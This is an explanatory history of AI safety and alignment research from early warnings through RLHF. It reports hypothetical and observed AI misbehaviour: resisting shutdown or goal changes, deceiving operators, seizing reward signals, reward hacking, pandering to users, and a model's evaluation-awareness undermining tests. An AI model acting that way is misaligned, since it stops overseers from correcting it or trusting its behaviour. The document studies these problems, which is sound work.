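# How AI safety and alignment became mainstream research topics

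## What AI safety, alignment and "mainstream" mean

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment, a large part of it, aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Around 2014, only a few researchers used "alignment" this way, and they were thinking of machines far more capable than any that existed. By 2026, it was also the common name for a stage in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Safety papers by then made up several percent of those accepted at the main machine-learning conferences. People in the field still use both terms differently, so any measure of the change depends on the definitions chosen.

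### Safety, ethics and existential risk

The scope of AI safety varies by source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious use or malfunction. The risks it covers range from malware to the effect of automation on wages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers and contributors from 13 countries, has a narrower scope. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, so it excludes policy research and self-driving cars.

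David Krueger recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that when researchers took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, they stretched it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, interprets this as an attempt to make worries about human extinction respectable by grouping them with more ordinary concerns. Counts of "AI safety papers" therefore depend on the definition used. A study that includes papers on safe driving will report a different total for the same conference than one that leaves them out.

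Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. One way AI might cause either is through loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Many safety researchers work on other problems. Krueger says that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. According to Krueger, people popularised the longer term because "AI safety" had become so broad.

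AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Its usual key terms are fairness, accountability and transparency. For a while some researchers grouped it with car safety under "short-term safety", and put extinction risk under "long-term safety". Krueger dislikes these labels, partly because AI ethics and car safety were almost entirely separate fields, and partly because "long-term" implies that the extinction risk is far away.

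### What a system is aligned with

A system can be very good at a task and still do the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI agent playing a racing game called CoastRunners. Its developers wanted it to race but trained it to get as high a score as possible, and it found that it could do so by going round in circles forever, without finishing the race.

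Gabriel divides the alignment problem into two questions. The technical question is how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question is what it ought to do and who has the right to decide. He doubts that engineers can finish the technical part and leave the philosophy for later, because the training method may limit which values a system can take on. For instance, an agent that learns by maximising a reward fits more easily with a morality of maximising happiness than with one based on rights that nobody may trade away.

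Even with a single user, "what people want" is ambiguous. Intent alignment means that the system does what its user means, while value alignment means that it acts on its user's values. Suppose a tenant asks a translation app to put a furious message to her landlord into French. An intent-aligned app keeps the angry tone and replaces an English idiom with a French equivalent instead of translating it word for word, since that is what she meant by "translate". A value-aligned app might suggest that she wait a day before sending the message, because she also cares about keeping her flat.

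In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger argues that people expect a tool such as a translation app to do the job they give it, not to solve all their problems. They might expect more of an agent that runs their affairs without waiting for instructions, which Krueger compares to handing over the keys to the kingdom. A mismatch in values becomes dangerous there, because an agent whose values differ somewhat from its owner's may do things the owner dislikes, and the owner may be unable to take back control. Krueger considers it an open question how closely the values would have to match.

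Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by intent alignment he meant that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Because this definition only requires the AI to try, an app that garbles a rare dialect because it had few examples to learn from is incompetent but not misaligned. Other definitions drop the word "trying". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception on which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so that aligning a system amounts to making it better at carrying out tasks. On that conception, garbling the dialect would be a failure of alignment.

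The Singapore Consensus refers to behaviour because scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much current research is therefore limited to "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This is reasonable given how little is known, but it makes it hard to express one of the field's older worries, that a system might behave well only as long as doing so served some other end.

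Alignment, on any of these definitions, is only one way to make AI safer. The same agenda uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after development and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also recommends confining AI agents to closed environments, where their mistakes do less damage. Such measures can help even if the system is badly misaligned.

### How developers make a language model

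Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training. They feed huge amounts of text to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, and adjust those settings so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model.

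A base model is trained only to continue text. Krueger illustrates this with GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. If a user typed a short list pairing "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", followed by "apple" and an arrow, GPT-3 would probably add "pomme". The model could translate, but it did not follow instructions, so the user had to write the request as a pattern for it to complete.

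Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it makes the base model usable without such tricks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), a textbook, covers two of its main methods in a chapter titled "Alignment". One is instruction fine-tuning, in which developers show the model many requests paired with good responses. The other uses human feedback, usually preference judgements. A person reads two answers to the same request, say two French versions of the tenant's message, and marks the better one. The method is attractive because choosing between two translations is much easier than writing a rule for what makes a translation good. With enough of these judgements, developers can adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people chose, which is called preference-based fine-tuning. Post-training also includes work that has little to do with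 preferences, such as rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematical problems.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training takes a lot of human labour, but Bengio and colleagues describe its computing needs as moderate. A university group that cannot afford pre-training can therefore still study post-training if someone else publishes a base model.

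A preference judgement records what a person picked, which is imperfect evidence of what they intend or value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. "Adaptive" refers to a point that Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen: people who have had little all their lives may come to want little, so satisfying their preferences leaves them deprived. More mundanely, a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to each user's opinions, as the Singapore Consensus notes. Such a chatbot does well on the measure its developers chose, but may not tell users what they meant to find out or serve what they care about.

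Developers also need to find out whether the training worked. Assurance means being able to show that a system is safe or aligned, as distinct from making it so. Krueger thinks this may well be the harder problem, because nobody writes a model's goals into it line by line. Developers shape the model by trial and error, much as people train a dog with treats, and then have to judge from the outside what it has learned. He argues that when a company describes its model as aligned, this means that, to the company, the model seems aligned. Testing does not always settle the matter. The Singapore Consensus cites an outside evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

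### Why conferences matter

Machine learning researchers build their reputations mainly on papers at a few large annual conferences, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. These conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline. Several other researchers review it without knowing who wrote it, and some months later the organisers accept a minority of the submissions. Machine learning also has journals, but they often take longer, and the field moves so fast that a method can be out of date before a journal prints it. Doctoral students applying for jobs count their accepted papers, as do the universities and company laboratories that might hire them.

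This gives reviewers considerable power over which subjects people study. Organisers recruit reviewers from the field's authors, so reviewers tend to share the field's view of which problems are real. According to Krueger, when the term "alignment" was new, many AI researchers doubted that it named a real problem, or thought it silly to talk about AI systems having goals. A student who spent two years on the subject risked having nothing to show an employer. Once reviewers start accepting papers on a topic, that risk falls, more students choose the topic, and some of them later become reviewers. New topics often enter a conference through workshops, which are small meetings on a single theme, held alongside the main conference, with lighter reviewing. A workshop paper helps a career less than a main conference paper, but the meeting lets people with an unusual interest find one another.

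Conference papers show only part of what happens inside companies. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models, and some of that secrecy protects trade secrets. A count of accepted papers would be much the same whether a company did very little safety work or did a great deal that never reached a conference.

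### Three senses of "mainstream"

Calling a research topic mainstream can mean that many people work on it, that institutions reward work on it with grants, jobs and places at conferences, or that most researchers accept the concern behind it. For alignment, that concern was that very capable AI systems might escape human control.

Working on alignment and fearing that AI could cause extinction often go together, but a person can work on alignment full time and reject that fear. Krueger reports a conversation with a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite, since "alignment" was then the term more closely tied to extinction. This is one remark, retold by someone with a stake in the argument, so it shows that the attitude is possible but not how common it is. The textbook chapter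 helps explain the attitude, since a student can learn instruction fine-tuning and training on human feedback as ways to build a better chatbot without forming any opinion about extinction.

The three senses can also diverge in other ways. A foundation or a government may fund a subject before many researchers work on it. A researcher may think that AI could end in catastrophe but keep working on image recognition because that is what her job and training have prepared her for. A history of how safety and alignment became mainstream therefore has to cover all three senses, with different evidence for each. The number of papers is a partial measure of how many people do the work, and acceptances and grants are a partial measure of what institutions will support. Finding out whether researchers share the concern requires asking them.

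## The problem and its name before machine learning took it up, 2000–2015

People worried about controlling intelligent machines long before it became a research field. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, wrote in a 1960 article that if people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which could set off an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

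Much of alignment research is an attempt to meet Good's condition. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden et al. (2023) describe most thought on the problem before 2000 as extremely speculative and date the start of formal work to the following decade.

### From Friendly AI to the control problem

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to comprehend. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology, the institute's mission until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It later turned to warning about the dangers of such machines, though Burden et al. say it is unclear exactly when its emphasis changed.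 It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2012 or 2013; the two histories give different years.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people on the whole. In 2001 he proposed that such a system should treat its idea of friendliness as a provisional estimate and revise it with experience. Under his later proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", the system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that this leaves open how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky intended this proposal as a design philosophy, and nobody could have built a system from it.

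Little of this happened in universities. Yudkowsky published online, and his essays led to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the later debate took place. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn paid for much of the early work. The ideas were also closely tied to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, and this hurt their reputation. The astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book about threats to civilisation, compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Christian Rapture. Burden et al. call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because nobody had yet backed such claims with formal theory or observation.

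Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the subject a place in academia when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together the previous decade's arguments. He defined a superintelligence as one much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and called the task of keeping such a system from harming its makers "the control problem". He divided possible solutions into limiting what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and shaping its goals. The second approach is close to what many researchers now call alignment.

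### Why a capable system might resist correction

The central argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious, or to hate anyone. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence does not settle what a system aims at. Bostrom's name for this is the orthogonality thesis: skill at prediction and planning can go with almost any goal, so a system will not acquire humane goals just by becoming cleverer.
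2. People find it very hard to write down everything they care about, so the goal they give the system will probably be at least slightly wrong.
3. Some things help with nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals.
4. Operators who notice the mistake will try to switch the system off or give it a new goal. Either would stop it from achieving the goal it has now, so it has a reason to prevent them, or to deceive them so that they never try.

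Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it has reason to stop anyone who interferes, because interference means fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because the system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

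Another fix is to build in an off switch and give the system a reason to let people use it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined this in a paper on corrigibility, the field's word for how readily a system lets people correct it. Suppose the system gives each outcome a score and does whatever it expects to score highest. It then has a reason to keep people away from the switch if shutdown scores less than carrying on, and a reason to make them press it if shutdown scores more.

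Giving shutdown the same value as carrying on also fails, as Burden et al. explain, because it rewards recklessness. Suppose carrying on safely and shutting down are each worth 5 points, and a gamble yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, which also averages 5. A system that can get itself switched off whenever the gamble fails gets 5 instead of 0, which raises the gamble's average to 7.5, so it gambles.

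All of this assumes a system that consistently maximises some score. Burden et al. note that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave this way, and that it is unclear whether an advanced AI would have to. The argument is much weaker for a system with muddled or shifting aims, which could still do harm but would not necessarily resist correction.

### The public argument, 2013–2015

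Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the first prominent AI researcher to take up the cause in public. The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, already discussed the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI. In 2013 he raised the problem on a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued in an article that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on its cover. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

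Many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy. *Book Review* (2020), a discussion of Russell's later book *Human Compatible*, treats both books partly as evidence that serious people thought the subject worth writing about. It considers Russell's book better evidence because he is an expert in AI, while Bostrom is a philosopher. Reputation doesn't establish whether either man is right, but it strongly influenced who would listen.

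The fullest exchange took place in November 2014 on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. It began with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition, accepted the techniques of AI but objected to the story people told about them, in which a superior being arrives and takes over. He compared this story to a religion. Every few years, he argued, it led people to promise more than the technology could do, after which funding dried up and careers ended. He said it also hid the people whose work the systems depended on, such as translators, who were not paid when automatic translation used their texts.

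Lanier proposed a thought experiment about the danger itself, in which somebody learns to print cheap drones that can kill people, and teenagers, terrorists or an AI might send out swarms of them. He thought it made no difference who sent them, because the harm comes from the drones, and society has to find a way to stop them from spreading in either case. He argued that worrying about the algorithm avoided that uncomfortable political problem, and that no existing algorithm was good enough to run such an attack anyway.

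Within days, MIRI responded with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which complained that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book and denied, among other things, that its case relied on "exponential" progress in AI.

Russell's more substantial reply came later that month. In the passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced on its site, his concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He also gave a reason why a small error in the goal can have large effects. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a system runs an office building and its score depends only on electricity use and the speed of the lifts. Temperature, light and fresh air do not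 count. Turning the heating down saves some power, but turning it off saves more, so the system may leave the office freezing even though nobody wants that.

This answers part of Lanier's case. His thought experiment fixes the weapon in advance and varies only who holds it, whereas Russell worried about a system that would find means its designers never considered. Russell added that a decision-maker on the internet could already act through billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. None of this answers Lanier's point that no such system existed in 2014. For that, Russell turned to the history of physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell acknowledged that this proved nothing about AI. It shows that a confident expert can be badly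 wrong about what is impossible, though one can find as many cases of experts whose doubts were sound.

Researchers in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, were harder to persuade. Their methods had begun to outperform others in 2012, after most of the field had neglected them for decades. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known deep learning researchers, compared worrying about hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. David Krueger recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all played down the danger at the time.

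Ng's joke had a serious argument behind it. Overpopulation on Mars might one day be a real problem, but nobody has settled there, and a plan drawn up now would rest on guesses about what a settlement would be like. Similarly, the neural networks of 2014 could label photographs and play Atari games, but nobody knew what design a human-level system would have. A researcher could easily spend a career on safeguards for a machine that no one would ever build. Meanwhile, AI was beginning to cause ordinary problems that people could study directly. But the comparison depends on having plenty of warning. If the safety research takes decades and the warning is short, waiting for the problem to appear is a bad plan, and neither side had a good way to predict how much time there was.

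### How "alignment" became the name

In the same Edge comment, Russell wrote that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and that it would have to solve the "value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate around people. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it.

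On 23 December 2014, about a month after Russell's comment, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a report by two of its researchers, Soares and Fallenstein. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". By this definition, no machine at the time could be aligned, because none was smarter than people.

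Soares and Fallenstein proposed research that was mostly mathematics. They thought that good behaviour in tests would never be enough, and cited an experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger shortcuts, so they wanted a theory that would explain why a system could be trusted before anyone built it. They took chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could run it, but programmers could learn from it what their practical programs were approximating.

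Nobody had an equivalent for general intelligence, and the problems on the agenda were parts of finding one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can be sure the copy will make the same choice, so it ought to cooperate. Under standard causal reasoning, however, the agent should still betray the copy, because its choice does not cause the copy's.

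Other parts of the agenda were closer to what machine-learning researchers did. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a very capable system of this kind might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Punishing its attempts, they argued, might only teach it to deceive the programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. They presented no experiments, and could hardly have run any with the systems of 2014.

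It is less certain who came up with the word "alignment" than when it appeared in print. The accounts of its origin are recollections, some of them secondhand. A MIRI staff member wrote years later that in 2014 MIRI and Russell both wanted a replacement for "Friendly AI", that neither liked Bostrom's "control problem", and that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation. Soares skimmed this account and said it didn't quite match his own memory. Another person who asked Russell at an event reported that he denied coining the name.

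The staff member also explained why MIRI left out "value". "Friendly" had made the whole problem sound like giving a machine good values, and "value alignment", as Russell used it, had much the same emphasis. MIRI wanted a neutral word that would also cover limiting a system's abilities, confining it, or getting it to do one difficult task without side effects. The new term soon reached readers outside MIRI's site, when Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, described the aim as systems "reliably aligned with human interests".

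Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment later became influential, at first used the word "control", which was still in the title of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* in February 2016. That November, in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016), he treated the three words as names for increasingly specific problems. Safety was the broadest, control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and value alignment meant building systems that share human preferences. He has since recalled that he switched to "alignment" in 2017, after a colleague at MIRI suggested it by email. In effect, he applied the new word to the problem he had been calling control, while MIRI continued to use it more broadly.

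The name "alignment" settled in 2018, when a newsletter and a forum for discussing the work adopted it. Shah (2019), in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, recalls sending the first issue of a research digest on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, a small readership by the standards of machine learning, but these were the people writing the papers and choosing the titles. The *AI Alignment Forum*, a website for technical discussion, opened in a trial version in July 2018 and officially in October. It replaced a forum that MIRI had built for "agent foundations", the mathematical programme that began with the 2014 agenda. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that agent foundations was only one approach and that the organisers wanted a wider scope.

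### The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants

Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from universities and companies met people who had been writing about superintelligence. An open letter from the conference recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the accompanying list of research priorities, which ranged from the effect of automation on jobs and legal liability for driverless cars to the control of superintelligent systems.

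Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away might still want reliable software, so the signatures are poor evidence that the field had accepted Bostrom's argument. But they did make it easier for a young researcher to say that safety was a legitimate research topic.

Musk gave the institute $10 million shortly after the conference, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The average grant, about $190,000, was modest even then, but a university researcher could accept it without joining an institute devoted to superintelligence. A grant from the institute also supported Christiano's blog. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which had contributed to the programme, made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published that year, described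 accidents in terms machine-learning researchers already used.

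## Research problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, 2016–2019

In early 2016, machine-learning researchers who took the warnings about superintelligence seriously could do little about them at work. MIRI's agenda relied on mathematics that few people in the field had studied, and there was no superintelligent machine to experiment on. Over the next three years, several groups found versions of the problem in existing systems, and the main conferences accepted some of their papers.

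### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems concerning accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It mentioned Bostrom's superintelligent agents mainly to set them aside, because such scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a laboratory then six months old.

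The first is negative side effects. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize broken vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for changes to the room doesn't work, because it gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing the room. It is better to penalize only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

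Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them. Amodei and colleagues cited the circuit that had become a radio, an example used in MIRI's agenda. They argued that such mistakes are a research topic, and not just carelessness by some designers, because they have common causes. For example, a robot never sees the whole office, so any reward based on what it sees can go wrong in the same way.

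Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when good feedback is slow or difficult to get. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. It could ask everyone in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't do that very often. It has to learn from a few thorough checks like this and many quick ones, such as whether any dirt is visible.

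Safe exploration matters because a system that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes that nobody can undo. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well if the engineers know in advance everything that could go wrong, which is less likely for a system that runs a power grid.

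The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash a pet with soap. This would matter less if the system could detect unfamiliar situations, but machine-learning systems are often confident when they are wrong. Some of the paper's authors had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then given noisy ones.

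This format suited machine-learning papers, which typically set a task, show that standard methods do badly on it, propose a better method and report the scores. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for most of their problems. To study side effects, a researcher could simulate a room with a block to move and many vases to avoid, and rearrange the vases each time so that the program could not memorise the layout. To study oversight, she could show the program its reward on only a tenth of its attempts and test whether it still learned nearly as fast. These experiments were cheap to run, and a reviewer could judge them without an opinion about superintelligence. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures, so by this definition some researchers had been working on AI safety for years.

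The disadvantage is that a fix for a weak system may not work on a strong one. In 2016, MIRI published its own list of machine-learning problems, which set a stricter standard. MIRI considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it worked only because the system did not have a certain fact or could not find a certain strategy. A program that leaves the vases alone in a toy room might not meet that standard.

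Other researchers soon built the test environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a set of small worlds made of squares, including one where the program should reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the reward they were given, but failed when that reward left out something the designers cared about. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the problem. The environments were useful because other researchers could compare new algorithms against these results.

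*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, called *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper", but the topics it named were still small research areas in 2019. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched publication databases for work up to 2019 and found a marked increase in safety research after 2015, using a broad definition of safety that included fairness, privacy and AI ethics. Research on explaining what models do contributed the most to this growth, while reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift were only beginning to emerge. They also warned that much of the interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, which their searches would partly miss.

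Conferences also began to hold workshops on safety. AAAI, a general AI conference, had held one on AI and ethics in 2015. The first safety workshop at a main machine-learning conference was probably "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", which met at ICML in June 2016 and again at NeurIPS that December. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped to organise both. NeurIPS had a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017, and ICLR had one on safe machine learning in 2019.

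### Alignment as a cooperative game

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Students there could do a computer science doctorate on alignment. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published a paper with Russell and two Berkeley roboticists at NeurIPS that year.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour, while the inverse method starts with someone's behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. The paper identified two flaws in using this method to teach a machine what people value. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches a woman make coffee and adopts her reward function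 will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she has no reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) described value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot are scored by the same reward function, which only the human knows. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so because it raises their shared score.

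In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would conclude that she wants staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

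People who want to teach a robot a task should not always do it as well as they can, and a robot that assumes they are doing so will misread them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones. A program played the human, though, so the result does not show how well real people would teach.

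The approach also offered an answer to the off-switch problem. In the slides for a talk called *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell argued that a robot should let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. Suppose it thinks that its next action is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose her 10, and that she knows which. If it goes ahead without letting her decide, the average result is 0. If it lets her decide, she will switch it off only in the bad case, which raises the average to 5. The argument depends on her judging correctly and on the robot being unsure, since a robot that is certain it is right expects to gain nothing by leaving the decision to her.

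Nobody could apply this directly to a real robot, because finding the best pair of strategies means planning for both players together, as if one could program the human too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this "clearly infeasible in reality". A follow-up paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), solved larger games, including one about cooking, but described value alignment in the real world as still far off.

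### Training on human preferences

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, tried a much simpler method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they asked people to watch two short clips of a program's behaviour and pick the better one. The researchers described this as a special case of the cooperative game, one in which the human can only state preferences.

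Researchers had trained programs on people's preferences for several years, but only on much simpler tasks. A program may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, too many for people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which clips of play people would prefer, and used it to score the rest.

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

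1. The program acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She chooses one, marks them as equally good, or says that she cannot compare them.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

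The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip, and these add up to a total for the clip. If *r_A* and *r_B* are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r_A* − *r_B*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

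Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the person's choice. Here the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the clip she chose. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives A a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and B about 0.18. If she picks A, the loss is about 0.20, and training changes the model only a little. If she picks B, the loss is about 1.70, and training changes the model much more, pushing the two scores towards each other.

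Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The team also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however far apart the scores are, so one careless click on an obvious pair cannot produce an enormous loss.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mostly on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program. They gave contractors one or two sentences of explanation for each task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's behaviour.

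On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true score, the method did slightly better than training on the score itself. The team suggested this was because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of them, but it often did worse than with ordinary training. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it beat the ordinary algorithm used for comparison. A program that tries random moves rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary training gave it little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

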